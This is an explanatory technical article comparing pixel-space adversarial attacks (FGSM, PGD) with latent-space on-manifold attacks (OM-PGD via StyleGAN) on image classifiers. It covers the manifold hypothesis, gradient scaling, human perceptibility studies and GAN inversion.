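# Off-manifold and on-manifold adversarial examples: pixel noise compared with latent-space perturbations

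## Images, classifiers and the data manifold

An adversarial example is an input altered so that a classifier mislabels it, although its true class (the correct label) has not changed. For example, an attacker might start with a scan of a handwritten 8 that an image classifier labels correctly. The attacker can change the brightness of its pixels directly, each by a limited amount. The result is the same 8 under random-looking specks, including in the background, where a clean scan has one constant shade. Or the attacker can change a short list of numbers from which a generative model draws the 8. The result is a clean digit in slightly different handwriting, with its tail gone. Either change can make the classifier give the wrong label. Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2018), in *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization*, produced both kinds of example for handwritten characters and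 for small pictures of clothes, where the second method removed the collar from a pullover.

*Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* (Lin, Lau and colleagues, 2020) also shows the contrast in a richer picture, a colour image from ImageNet, which is a large collection of labelled photographs. The paper attacks the image in both ways and displays the differences from the original. Projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly adjusts the pixels to increase the classifier's loss within a fixed limit on the size of the change, left fine, high-frequency differences. On-manifold PGD (OM-PGD), which applies the same procedure to the generative model's latent variables, altered the regions that carry the picture's meaning.

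### Pixel space, loss and gradient

A colour picture 256 pixels wide and 256 high has three numbers per pixel, for red, green and blue, which makes 256 × 256 × 3 = 196,608 numbers. Listed in a fixed order, these numbers are the coordinates of a point in pixel space, which has 196,608 dimensions. Every possible picture of that size is a point in this space, whether it shows a dog or television static. A pixel perturbation δ is another list of 196,608 numbers, and adding it to a picture x moves the picture to the point x + δ.

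A classifier f_θ, where θ stands for the weights adjusted during training, takes such a point and returns a probability for each class. The loss L(f_θ(x), y_true) measures how badly these probabilities fit the true class. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the classifier gives the true class, so a probability of 0.9 gives a loss of about 0.1 and a probability of 0.01 gives a loss of about 4.6.

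Training adjusts θ to lower the loss on a fixed set of pictures. An attack instead changes the picture to raise the loss while θ stays fixed, as described in MIT lecture notes. In each round of adversarial training, an attack alters the training pictures to raise the current classifier's loss, and an update to θ then lowers the loss on these adversarial examples.

Both searches rely on a gradient. For an attack on the pixels, the gradient ∇ₓL is a list of 196,608 numbers, each giving the rate at which the loss rises as one coordinate of the picture rises and the others stay put. For a small δ,

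L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + Σᵢ (∂L/∂xᵢ) δᵢ.

If the loss gradient's entry for a coordinate is 3, raising that coordinate by 0.01 adds about 0.03 to the loss. If the entry is −3, the attacker lowers the coordinate to increase the loss. This calculation does not depend on whether the result still looks like a photograph.

The attacker also needs a limit, since anyone free to change every pixel could replace the dog with a cat. The most common limit uses the L∞ norm, ‖δ‖∞ = maxᵢ |δᵢ|, which is the largest change to any one number. Image files usually store each number as a whole step from 0 to 255, and classifiers commonly take them rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Lin and colleagues chose a limit of ε = 4/255, which lets each number shift by at most four steps. A perturbation has an L∞ norm of 4/255 whether it shifts one number by four steps or all 196,608 of them, but its ordinary straight-line length (the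 L2 norm, the square root of the summed squares) is about 0.016 in the first case and about 7 in the second.

A norm of this kind measures only the size of a change. In *Disentangling Safe and Unsafe Image Corruptions via Anisotropy and Locality*, Muthukumar, Pal and colleagues (2025) point out that it does not account for the direction of the change or where in pixel space it starts. Equal steps towards static and towards another plausible photograph use the same amount of the perturbation budget. Distinguishing them requires some description of where plausible photographs lie in pixel space.

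### The manifold hypothesis

Natural images are very rare among all possible combinations of pixels. Loaiza-Ganem, Ross and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Generative Models through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, imagine someone filling in every pixel at random until a person accepts the result as a natural image, which for all practical purposes never happens. Yet one can always deform a natural image slightly and still have a natural image. According to the manifold hypothesis, which combines these two observations, realistic images lie on or near a smooth surface, called the data manifold, with far fewer dimensions than pixel space. *3L-D* (2026), a paper on low-light photography, says that the manifold's dimension reflects the number of independent ways in which the pictures vary.

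*A Survey and Comparative Evaluation of Intrinsic Dimension Estimators* (2025) includes 698 greyscale pictures of a sculpted face, each made of 64 × 64 = 4,096 pixel values. Only the camera position (two numbers) and the lighting (one number) vary, so the pictures should lie on a three-dimensional surface in a 4,096-dimensional space.

Nobody can list the factors for ordinary photographs, so researchers estimate the dimension statistically. *MGPO* (2026) cites a range of 26 to 43 for ImageNet pictures, from work by Pope and colleagues in 2021. Such estimates are rough. Those from the eight estimators in the 2025 survey ranged from 3.5 to 25.7 for the sculpture pictures, and from 7.9 to 84.7 for 784-pixel images of handwritten 1s, where the expected dimension is between 8 and 11. Even the highest of these is far below the number of pixels, which is all the hypothesis requires.

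Evidence from image generation is less direct. In *Back to Basics*, Li and He (2025) embedded two-dimensional data in a 512-dimensional space and trained a network with layers only 256 units wide to generate more of it from noisy samples. The network produced reasonable results when it predicted the clean data and failed badly when it predicted the noise. A network this narrow has to discard some of the noise, which spans all 512 dimensions, but it can keep the data, which need only two. Li and He found the same difference on ImageNet when their networks processed large blocks of pixels, as one would expect if photographs occupy few dimensions and noise occupies all of them.

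None of this proves the manifold hypothesis. *Polynomial Denoisers on the Image Manifold* (2026) describes the low dimension of image data as an empirical and conjectural premise, and places real images near a manifold rather than exactly on it. There may also be several manifolds. *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* (2026) reviews evidence that different classes of image lie on disconnected surfaces, possibly of different dimensions. Stutz and colleagues work with "class manifolds", such as one for handwritten 5s and another for 6s.

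Researchers in this field use the word "manifold" loosely. In mathematics, a manifold of dimension k must look like flat k-dimensional space near every point, so a surface that crosses itself does not qualify. Lin and colleagues concede in a footnote that they mean only that images have lower-dimensional representations, and that this may not meet the mathematical definition.

### Tangent and normal directions

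A smooth curve on a sheet of paper can represent the data manifold, with the paper representing pixel space. Each point on the paper has two coordinates, whereas a real picture has 196,608. At any point on the curve, the tangent direction runs along the curve and the normal direction is perpendicular to it.

Suppose the curve is a circle with a radius of 10 centimetres. A step of 1 millimetre in the normal direction puts the pen 1 millimetre off the curve. The same step in the tangent direction puts it only 0.005 millimetres off, because the curve bends very little over that distance. After a tangent step of 1 centimetre, the gap is 0.5 millimetres. An image can therefore move slightly, but not far, in a tangent direction and stay on the manifold.

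*MAD* (2025) describes meaningful variation in images as following the manifold, and low-magnitude variation as running at right angles to it. A manifold of dimension k in a pixel space of D dimensions has k independent tangent directions and a much larger number, D − k, of normal ones. According to Peng, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Model Inversion Through the Lens of the Manifold Hypothesis*, a random direction has only about √(k/D) of its length in the tangent directions. If k is 43 and D is 196,608, that is 1.5 per cent, so random pixel noise points almost entirely away from the manifold. A classifier's gradient is not random, however, so measurements are needed to tell whether a pixel attack does the same.

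Measuring a picture's distance from the manifold requires projecting the picture to the nearest point on the manifold. The distance is the length of that move. *Geometric Understanding of Deep Learning* (2018) treats cleaning noisy photographs as this kind of projection. Projecting a noisy human face onto a learned manifold of human faces gives a clean face, while projecting it onto a manifold of cat faces gives a meaningless result.

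### Generators and latent codes

Nobody has a formula for the data manifold, so researchers use a generator instead, a trained model G that turns a latent code z, a list of k numbers, into an image G(z). The images that G can produce form a surface that approximates the real manifold.

A small change to one coordinate of the code z moves the image in one tangent direction of the generator's surface. Peng and colleagues explain that the k directions ∂G/∂z₁, …, ∂G/∂zₖ span the surface's tangent space if they are linearly independent. A latent perturbation λ changes the image from G(z) to G(z + λ), which is still an output of G however large λ is.

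A photograph does not come with a code, so inversion searches for the code whose generated image best matches it. The match is imperfect, and the supplement to *Dual Manifold Adversarial Robustness* notes that some fine-grained detail disappears.

Four types of generator are relevant here. A variational autoencoder (VAE) learns an encoder that turns images into codes and a decoder that rebuilds the images from those codes, and it keeps the codes close to a bell-shaped distribution. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains its generator against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. A normalizing flow turns a code into an image through steps that can each be reversed exactly. A diffusion model starts from random noise and gradually removes it until an image remains.

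VAEs and GANs usually use a latent code with fewer dimensions than the image. For example, the StyleGAN that Lin and colleagues trained on 256 × 256 images has a basic latent space of 512 dimensions, although they work with an extended version of it. A normalizing flow's code has as many dimensions as the image because each of its steps must be reversible.

The size of a diffusion model's latent space depends on where the model runs. If it runs on pixels, the starting noise has as many numbers as the image. Latent diffusion, which Li and He call the default choice today, runs on the codes of an autoencoder, and the widely used one turns a 256 × 256 picture into 32 × 32 × 4 = 4,096 numbers. Some newer encoders don't reduce the number of values. *Diffusion Transformers with Representation Autoencoders* (Zheng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes one that turns the same picture into 256 blocks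 of 768 numbers, or 196,608, exactly as many as the pixels hold. A latent code of that size need not confine the image to a thin surface.

### How a perturbation is made and where the image lands

An on-manifold adversarial example lies on the data manifold, and an off-manifold one does not. The terms "pixel" and "latent" describe what the attacker changed. Pixel changes often produce off-manifold examples and latent changes often produce on-manifold ones, but there are exceptions in both directions.

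A pixel perturbation can stay on or near the data manifold. For example, adding the same small amount to every pixel value in a photograph makes it look like the same scene with a slightly longer exposure. Conversely, a generator can produce images outside the real manifold. One latent attack by Stutz and colleagues produced an irregular letter "A" that, strictly speaking, lies outside the true set of letters. A latent perturbation can also move so far along the real manifold that a 5 becomes a 6. The classifier's new label is then correct, so the image is not an adversarial example.

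Some attacks mix the two methods. *Latent Geometric Chords for Query-Efficient Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2026) builds its perturbation from the difference between two points on the generator's manifold. An image plus this difference may not lie on the manifold. This gives the attack a larger space to search, because an ordinary latent attack on a code of k numbers can search at most k dimensions, while the differences can span up to 2k.

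Much of the literature uses "off-manifold" and "on-manifold" to describe both how an attacker changes an image and where the changed image lies. Lin and colleagues call adversarial training on pixel perturbations "off-manifold" and training on latent ones "on-manifold". Stutz and colleagues were more careful at first, using "regular" for pixel attacks that are not constrained to the manifold. They concluded that regular examples are essentially off-manifold only after measuring distances. *Breaking Latent Prior Bias in Detectors for Generalizable AIGC Image Detection* (2025) still uses "on-manifold" for perturbations of a generative model's starting code, and contrasts them with "pixel-space" attacks. So when a paper calls an attack off-manifold, the label may describe only how the attacker made the change, with no measurement of where the image ended up.

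## How PGD perturbs pixels

PGD looks for the pixel perturbation δ that raises a classifier's loss the most while changing no pixel value by more than ε. Lin and colleagues write the problem as

maximise L(f_θ(x + δ), y_true) subject to ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε.

Any change that makes the true class less probable helps this version of the attack, because it doesn't target a specific wrong label. The limit applies to each pixel value separately, so the allowed images fill a high-dimensional cube centred on x, with sides of length 2ε. A neural network's loss is not a simple function of its input, so no formula gives the point of highest loss in that cube, and the attack follows the gradient instead.

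### The one-step attack

PGD grew out of the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, introduced. FGSM relies on the linear approximation of the loss, in which changing pixel value i by δᵢ adds gᵢδᵢ, where gᵢ is that value's entry in the gradient. The most an attacker can gain from this value is ε|gᵢ|, by moving it the full distance ε in the direction of gᵢ's sign. Doing this for every value at once gives

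δ = ε · sign(∇ₓL(f_θ(x), y_true)).

The size of gᵢ affects how much the move changes the loss, but not how far the value moves. A value with a gradient of 0.001 moves as far as one with a gradient of 3, because the L∞ limit applies to each value separately. An L2 limit applies to the changes in all the values combined, so the best step is proportional to the gradient, as Laidlaw, Singla and Feizi (2020) note in *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness*.

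### The PGD loop

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard attack. It repeats the FGSM step with a smaller step size and recomputes the gradient each time. Lin and colleagues run it with ε = 4/255 and a step of 1/255:

1. Draw each entry of δ at random between −4/255 and 4/255.
2. Run the classifier on x + δ and compute the gradient of the loss.
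3. Add 1/255 to each entry of δ whose gradient is positive, and subtract 1/255 where it is negative.
4. Clip δ, which means resetting any entry above 4/255 to 4/255 and any entry below −4/255 to −4/255.
5. Go back to step 2, until the loop has run 5 times (PGD-5) or 50 times (PGD-50).

As a formula, steps 2 to 4 are

δₜ₊₁ = Clip_ε[δₜ + ε_iter · sign(∇L(f_θ(x + δₜ), y_true))],

where ε_iter is the step size. The clip is the "projection" in the attack's name, since it returns the picture to the nearest point of the cube. Implementations usually also keep the pixel values of the picture itself between 0 and 1.

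Suppose one entry starts at 1.5/255 and its gradient stays positive. It moves to 2.5/255, 3.5/255, and then 4.5/255, which the clip cuts back to 4/255. An entry that starts at −4/255 needs eight steps to reach the opposite limit, so PGD-5 leaves it at 1/255. If no gradient changed sign, five steps would bring 62.5 per cent of the entries to a limit. In fifty steps, an entry can cross its whole range several times as its gradient changes sign.

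Yang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking PGD Attack*, measured how many entries end up at the limit. They attacked an adversarially trained classifier of 32 × 32-pixel CIFAR-10 photographs, with ε = 8/255. After seven steps using the sign of the gradient, 86.9 per cent of the entries were at the limit. With the raw gradient, 59.1 per cent were at the limit and many entries had barely left zero. The sign version was also a slightly stronger attack, reducing the classifier's accuracy to 43.19 per cent, compared with 44.54 per cent for the raw gradient.

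The attack can work without the sign, though. Yang and colleagues then let the raw steps accumulate beyond the limit and clipped only the copy of δ fed to the classifier. This attack did slightly better than ordinary PGD (42.88 per cent) with only 70.6 per cent of entries at the limit. So the nearly uniform size of PGD noise is due in good part to the usual algorithm, and a perturbation can fool a classifier without being so uniform.

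Different random starts lead PGD to different perturbations. Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points on each of several pictures. The final losses were similar, with no extreme outliers. The perturbations were about as far apart as random points in the cube, and the angles between them were close to 90 degrees. A picture therefore has many very different adversarial noise patterns that are about equally damaging. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no other attack based only on gradients would find much higher losses.

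### Where the grain comes from

The objective does not require neighbouring pixels to change together. The L∞ limit applies to each value separately, so shuffling the entries of δ leaves its norm unchanged. Brightening a whole patch of sky by 4/255 has the same L∞ norm as moving alternate pixels up and down by 4/255. Each step moves every value up or down by the same amount, and the image becomes grainy where neighbours move in opposite directions. With a limit of 4/255, two adjacent pixels that started equal can end up 8/255 apart.

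The gradient in an image classifier usually doesn't keep the same sign across large areas, so PGD usually doesn't produce smooth patches. Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2023), in *Saliency strikes back*, traced much of the fine detail in gradients to the layers that shrink an image inside the network. A max-pooling layer, for example, keeps only the largest number in each small block. When the computer works backwards to find the gradient, it assigns all of it to that number's position and none to the others, which produces a checkerboard pattern. An average-pooling layer shares the gradient equally across the block.

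Muzellec and colleagues found that in a ResNet50, an image classifier, the high-frequency content of the gradient jumped at each max-pooling operation. The same jumps appeared in an untrained ResNet50, so some of this content comes from the network's design rather than its training. The researchers also found that filtering out the high frequencies barely worsened the gradient's linear prediction of the network's output, so much of the fine detail may have little effect on that output. The sign step can still exaggerate this detail, because it moves a pixel with a small gradient entry as far as one with a large entry.

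Training probably contributes as well. *The Shape of Events* (2026) attributes the success of FGSM and PGD to convolutional networks' reliance on high-frequency texture. Its ordinary network had noisy, high-frequency patterns in its first-layer filters, while a network trained with a method that favours edges had smoother filters and was more resistant to high-frequency noise.

### A linear example

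A linear classifier shows how such small changes can add up. In this example, it computes a score s = Σᵢ wᵢxᵢ + b for a 256 × 256 colour picture and chooses one class if the score is positive and another if it is negative. Each of its 196,608 weights is randomly set to 0.01 or −0.01.

To raise the score, the attacker adds 4/255 to every pixel value with a positive weight and subtracts 4/255 from every other value. Each change raises the score by only 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.00016, but together they raise it by 196,608 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 31.

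If a coin toss decides the direction for each value instead, the contributions mostly cancel, and the shift has an average of zero and a standard deviation of √196,608 × 0.01 × 4/255 ≈ 0.07. The worst-case shift is about 443 times this standard deviation. Yet the two perturbations have the same L∞ norm and L2 length, and they look alike because a pattern that follows random weights is itself random speckle.

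The attacker could also try a smoother perturbation, such as moving all the values in each 16 × 16 block of a colour channel up or down together. The weights within a block then largely cancel, so choosing the better direction for each of the 768 blocks shifts the score by only about 1.5.

| Every value changes by 4/255 | Shift in score | L2 length |
|---|---|---|
| each value in its worst direction | 31 | 7 |
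| each 16 × 16 block in its worst direction | about 1.5 | 7 |
| each value in a random direction | 0.07 (one standard deviation) | 7 |
| all values in the same direction | 0.07 (one standard deviation) | 7 |

For this classifier, restricting the attack to smooth perturbations removes about 95 per cent of its effect. A classifier whose neighbouring weights had the same sign would be vulnerable to smooth perturbations as well as grainy ones.

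Goodfellow and colleagues state that, in general, the score can shift by εmn when the model has n weights of average size m. The shift grows with the number of pixels even though no pixel changes by more than ε. They tested this on a linear model that distinguishes handwritten 3s from 7s, for which FGSM gives exactly the worst perturbation. With ε = 0.25, the error rate rose from 1.6 to 99 per cent. The perturbation was the sign of the model's weights, and a person would not readily connect it with 3s and 7s.

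They also tested training on random noise as a defence for a small neural network. The network misclassified 89.4 per cent of FGSM examples after ordinary training and 86.2 per cent after training on digits with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel. Random noise rarely points in a harmful direction, so the network learned little from it.

### Confining PGD to fewer dimensions

In the linear model, if the attacker can change only a random tenth of the pixel values, the worst-case shift in the example falls from 31 to about 3.1. Restoring the original shift would take ten times the ε. Researchers can test this prediction on real networks.

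Godfrey, Kvinge and colleagues (2023), in *How many dimensions are required to find an adversarial example?*, ran this test on a ResNet50 trained on ImageNet, whose input has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 values. For each of 10,000 validation images, they picked a random subset of these values, ran PGD on that subset alone, and recorded whether the network gave the wrong label. They repeated this for a range of subset sizes and budgets, and adjusted the step size because some standard choices were too small for the perturbation ever to reach the full budget. They counted any wrong label as a success, even on images that the network already got wrong. The network's accuracy on unaltered images was about 73 per cent.

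PGD's success fell substantially only when the attacker controlled less than about 10 per cent of the values, or some 15,000 of them. The curves for different subset sizes had the same shape, and they lined up almost exactly once Godfrey and colleagues plotted success against

ε × (dim V / dim X),

where dim V is the number of dimensions open to the attacker and dim X is the number in the whole picture. With an L2 limit, the curves lined up when they used the square root of the ratio. An attacker with a tenth of the dimensions thus needs about 10 times the L∞ budget, or about 3.2 times the L2 budget, for the same success. Smaller networks trained on handwritten digits and on CIFAR-10 followed the same rule.

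Both versions follow from the linear model. Under an L∞ limit, the largest shift is ε times the sum of the available |wᵢ|, so a random tenth of the weights gives about a tenth of the full shift. Under an L2 limit, it is ε times the square root of the sum of the available wᵢ², so a random tenth gives about √0.1, or 32 per cent, of the full shift. The 10 per cent threshold can't be a universal constant, because by the same formulas an attacker whose ε is only just sufficient will become less successful as soon as any dimensions are unavailable.

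The subsets in this experiment were random, and Godfrey and colleagues stress that an attacker who chooses the dimensions carefully can probably do better. A generator with 512 latent coordinates has at most 512 tangent directions at any image, or 0.26 per cent of the 196,608 dimensions of a 256 × 256 picture. For 512 random directions, the formula gives an L2 budget about 20 times that of an unrestricted attack. That estimate is unreliable for latent attacks, because the tangent directions are those in which the generator's images vary and so are far from random.

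### What the linear model leaves out

A linear classifier has the same gradient everywhere, so one FGSM step finds its single best perturbation. In real networks, Mądry and colleagues found many nearly perpendicular perturbations, which could not exist in a linear model. Some pointed slightly against the gradient at the original picture, and the match with that gradient got worse as the perturbations grew. This is why PGD recomputes the gradient at every step. Against Lin and colleagues' adversarially trained classifier, the extra steps lowered accuracy by about another nine percentage points.

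*Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) challenges the linear explanation more directly. Many networks consist of linear pieces joined at bends, and the paper counts the pieces along a line from a picture. The picture and its FGSM version were on different pieces, and the line between them crossed more bends than a line in a random direction. The paper concludes that this falsifies the linear explanation's basic assumption. But counting bends does not measure how sharp they are. A network with many slight bends could still follow the linear scaling rule on average, which would reconcile this result with that of Godfrey and colleagues.

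The example also uses weights with random signs and a single score. A network that has learned anything about images will respond to some smooth changes, and smooth pixel attacks exist.

### What the budget says about visibility

The budget limits the size of each change, but it does not guarantee that people won't notice the changes. Goodfellow and colleagues originally justified small budgets by arguing that image files discard differences below 1/255, so a sensible classifier should ignore changes that small. Image files preserve changes of 4/255, so experiments are needed to determine whether people notice them.

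Two experiments got different results on whether people can see perturbations with a budget of 4/255. In *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (2025), people identified perturbed images most of the time at 4/255 and above, and over 80 per cent of the time at 8/255. In *An h-space Based Adversarial Attack for Protection Against Few-shot Personalization* (2025), 26 volunteers saw face photographs beside perturbed copies and had to say which was perturbed or that they were the same. At 4/255 they were wrong 65 per cent of the time, about as often as if they had guessed among the three answers. The noise in that study was meant to stop image generators from imitating a person's face, so it may look different from noise that fools a classifier.

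In *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019) had people increase the perturbation until they could just see it. They used three animal pictures of 299 × 299 pixels and analysed the answers of 42 participants. On a picture of a panda, the median participant noticed FGSM noise when the pixel values had changed by about 4 steps on average, almost exactly Lin and colleagues' limit.

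On a picture of a macaw, participants noticed PGD noise at an L2 length of about 1,049, measured in steps of the 0-to-255 scale. When every value moved by the same amount towards mid-grey, they didn't notice until the length reached about 4,402, roughly four times as large. Visibility also depended on position, with changes to 288 red values becoming visible at 37 steps when they were around a cat's eyes and at 62 steps when they were scattered at random. Sen and colleagues concluded that no pixel p-norm, the family that includes L2, matches human perception.

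Two attacks with the same ε can differ greatly in how much they distort a picture. *VeilLens* (2026) compares two attacks at ε = 8/255, one of which changed 99.3 per cent of the pixels and the other 61.3 per cent. The first scored 7.7 times as high on LPIPS, which measures visual difference by comparing how a neural network responds to two images. LPIPS is a better guide to visibility than pixel distance. Laidlaw and colleagues showed people pairs of images for a second each, and the share who called them different correlated with LPIPS at 0.94 across seven kinds of attack. Visibility also depends on the picture, and *VIP* (2025) reports that noise shows up more in uniform regions.

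The budget also excludes some changes that people would hardly notice. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* (2022) gives the example of slightly rotating or shifting the whole image. If an image with a sharp edge between black and white shifts sideways by one pixel, the values along the edge change by up to 255 steps, about 64 times what a budget of 4/255 allows.

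## How OM-PGD perturbs a latent code

OM-PGD has the same aim as PGD but changes the latent code instead of the pixels. Given an image G(w) that a generator draws from the code w, it looks for the latent perturbation λ that raises the classifier's loss the most while changing no coordinate of the code by more than η:

maximise L(f_θ(G(w + λ)), y_true) subject to ‖λ‖∞ ≤ η.

This problem sets no limit on how much a pixel can change. The attacker changes the latent code, and the generator determines which pixels change and by how much.

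### Earlier latent attacks

Lin and colleagues introduced the name OM-PGD in 2020, but by then researchers had been searching latent spaces for adversarial examples for nearly three years. In *The Robust Manifold Defense* (2017), Jalal, Ilyas and colleagues searched for two codes, z and z′, whose images G(z) and G(z′) were close together in pixel space but whose classifier outputs were as different as possible. They argued that this search is easier than one over pixels because a code has far fewer coordinates than an image.

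Jalal and colleagues used a variant of the attack against DefenseGAN, a defence that replaces each picture with the closest image a GAN can generate and classifies the replacement. An attack by other researchers had reduced DefenseGAN's accuracy to 55 per cent. The variant searched for a code whose image stayed within the same pixel distance of the original picture, and reduced the accuracy to 3 per cent.

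Song, Shu and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, generated adversarial images without a pixel limit or an original picture. They gave a GAN a class label and a random code, then searched near that code for an image that a classifier would mislabel. One term in their objective kept the code near its starting point, since otherwise the search might always have ended at the same image. Another term favored images that the GAN's built-in classifier confidently assigned to the intended class.

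Five people labelled each image, because there was no original picture to supply the true class. One of the attacked classifiers had a mathematical guarantee that no pixel perturbation with ε = 0.1 could fool it on more than 5.8 per cent of handwritten digits. All the images that Song and colleagues made for the test fooled this classifier, and people recognised 88.8 per cent of them as the intended digit. The guarantee still holds, because it covers only small changes to existing pictures.

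The attack by Stutz and colleagues is closer to OM-PGD. They used an encoder to find the code of a test picture, then followed the gradient to a perturbation of that code, with η = 0.3. Some earlier researchers had sampled codes at random, and others had perturbed the pixels and then projected the result onto the manifold. The learned codes had only 10 coordinates, which they kept between −2 and 2. They trained a separate generator for each class so that the true class would be less likely to change. They found on-manifold examples significantly harder to obtain than pixel examples.

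In *Metrics and Methods for Robustness Evaluation of Neural Networks with Generative Models* (March 2020), Buzhinsky, Nerinovsky and Tripakis ran a version of PGD in the latent spaces of GANs and autoencoders. They limited each perturbation by how probable it would be as random noise, and found perturbations that were perceptually smaller than those in earlier work. In September 2020, Lin and colleagues applied FGSM and PGD to the latent code and called the results OM-FGSM and OM-PGD. They used ImageNet photographs, which are more varied than the digits, clothes and faces used in earlier studies.

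### StyleGAN's latent codes

Lin and colleagues used StyleGAN, a generator that Karras, Laine and Aila (2018) introduced in *A Style-Based Generator Architecture for Generative Adversarial Networks*. StyleGAN consists of two networks. The mapping network turns a code z, which is 512 numbers drawn at random from a bell-shaped distribution, into a second code w, also of 512 numbers. The synthesis network generates the image from w. The latent spaces containing z and w are called Z and W.

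The second code, w, has a less distorted latent space. Suppose the training pictures include men and women with short hair but only women with long hair. Random z codes must almost never produce a long-haired man, so the mapping from Z to image features has to curve to exclude that combination. The w codes don't have to follow any fixed distribution, so the mapping network can undo much of this curvature. A straight step in W is then more likely to change only one feature.

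The synthesis network starts from the same small grid for every image and works up to higher resolutions. Each of its layers holds a stack of feature maps, which are grids of numbers that record how strongly some feature is present at each position. For each map, the network computes a scale and a shift from w, and applies them to the whole map:

new map = scale × (map − mean) / (standard deviation) + shift.

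The code therefore can't single out one position directly. StyleGAN adds a separate grid of random noise at each layer to produce irregular detail, such as the exact placement of hairs. In OM-PGD, Lin and colleagues perturb only the code, not this noise.

StyleGAN has two layers for each resolution, so it uses 14 layers to generate a 256 × 256 image, which passes through seven resolutions (4, 8, 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256). Normally every layer receives the same w. In the extended latent space, W+, each layer has its own 512-number w, so the code contains 14 × 512 = 7,168 numbers, and an attacker can alter coarse features such as pose separately from fine ones such as colour.

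In *Image2StyleGAN*, Abdal, Qin and Wonka (2019) proposed W+ because they could not reproduce given photographs reasonably well with codes from Z or W. With W+ codes, a StyleGAN trained only on human faces could reproduce cats, paintings and cars fairly well. But when they blended the codes of two non-face pictures of the same kind, the images in between were poor. A W+ code that reproduces a picture well may therefore have neighbours that don't look realistic.

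The first version of Lin and colleagues' paper places the codes in W. The version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and its *Supplementary Material* use W+. The attack can move in at most 7,168 tangent directions from a W+ code, or 3.6 per cent of the dimensions of pixel space, compared with 0.26 per cent from a w code. If these directions were random, the scaling rule of Godfrey and colleagues would give an L2 budget about 5 times that of an unrestricted attack for a W+ code, and about 20 times for a w code.

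### Finding the code of a photograph

To attack an existing photograph x, the attacker must first invert it. Lin and colleagues search for the W+ code that minimises a weighted sum of two distances:

w = argmin [ LPIPS(G(w), x) + ‖G(w) − x‖₁ ].

The second term is the L1 distance, which adds up the absolute differences between corresponding pixel values in the two images. The first term uses LPIPS, a measure of visual difference. Zhang, Isola and colleagues (2018) designed it in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Deep Features as a Perceptual Metric* because pixel distances often don't match how different two images look to people. For example, blurring a picture makes it look very different but changes its pixel values little.

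To compute LPIPS, one runs both pictures through a network that has already learned a visual task, usually classification. At each position in a layer, the network produces a list of activations, which show how strongly it responds to different features there. LPIPS rescales each list to length one, subtracts one picture's list from the other's, and multiplies each entry of the difference by a weight. It then squares and adds the entries, averages over the positions in the layer, and sums over several layers:

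LPIPS(x, x′) = Σₗ (1/Nₗ) Σₚ ‖vₗ ⊙ (yₗₚ − y′ₗₚ)‖².

Here, yₗₚ and y′ₗₚ are the two pictures' rescaled lists at position p of layer l, Nₗ is the number of positions in that layer, vₗ is the list of weights, and ⊙ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

The weights come from human judgments. Zhang and colleagues showed people a small patch of a photograph and two distorted copies, and asked which copy was closer to the original. Even without the weights, distances between network activations matched people's choices 67 to 69 per cent of the time, compared with 63.2 per cent for L2 distance. A typical person would have scored only 73.9 per cent, because people often disagree.

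Abdal and colleagues tested different ways of measuring how closely the generated image matched the original during inversion. With pixel error alone, the search reproduced the general colours but smoothed away details, and it pulled images of cars and paintings towards the generator's average face. Combining pixel error with a perceptual distance worked best.

Abdal and colleagues' search took 5,000 gradient steps and just under seven minutes per image on one graphics processor. At that speed, one processor would need about a year to invert the 76,680 pictures in Lin and colleagues' dataset, although those pictures are much smaller than the 1024 × 1024 images that Abdal and colleagues used.

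Inversion is imperfect even when some latent code reproduces the image exactly. Abdal and colleagues inverted a photograph, then inverted the resulting image, and so on for seven rounds. From the second round on, the generator had produced the input, so an exact code had to exist, but the images still lost more detail each round.

### OM-ImageNet

If an attack starts from a rough copy of a photograph, these errors, rather than λ, might change the classifier's answer. Lin and colleagues avoided this problem by building OM-ImageNet, a dataset in which the generator produced every image from a known latent code.

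They selected 69,480 training pictures and 7,200 test pictures from Mixed-10, a collection of ImageNet photographs in 10 broad classes, with equal numbers from each class in each set. They cropped the photographs to squares, resized them to 256 × 256 pixels, and trained a StyleGAN on Mixed-10's training pictures, using 25 million pictures, counting repeats. They then inverted every selected photograph and stored its code w, the redrawn picture G(w), the original photograph and the class label.

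The redrawn image, G(w), then replaces the photograph. Because the code w produces this image exactly, any difference between G(w) and G(w + λ) comes from the perturbation λ. Lin and colleagues call this dataset's manifold information exact, which is true of their StyleGAN's manifold but not of the manifold of real images.

### The OM-PGD loop

Lin and colleagues set η = 0.02 and the step size to 0.005. For a picture in OM-ImageNet, the attack runs as follows:

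1. Take the stored code w, and draw each entry of λ at random between −0.02 and 0.02.
2. Generate the picture G(w + λ).
3. Run the classifier on this picture and compute the loss.
4. Work backwards through the classifier to find the gradient for each pixel value, and then backwards through the generator to find the gradient for each latent coordinate.
5. Add 0.005 to each entry of λ whose gradient is positive, and subtract 0.005 where it is negative.
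6. Clip every entry of λ to the range from −0.02 to 0.02.
7. Go back to step 2, until the loop has run 5 times (OM-PGD-5) or 50 times (OM-PGD-50).

As a formula, steps 2 to 6 are

λₜ₊₁ = Clip_η[λₜ + η_iter · sign(∇L(f_θ(G(w + λₜ)), y_true))],

where η_iter is the step size and the gradient is with respect to λ. The weights of the classifier and the generator stay fixed throughout. OM-FGSM takes a single step.

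Apart from the generator, this is the pixel attack again, and the step is still a quarter of the budget.

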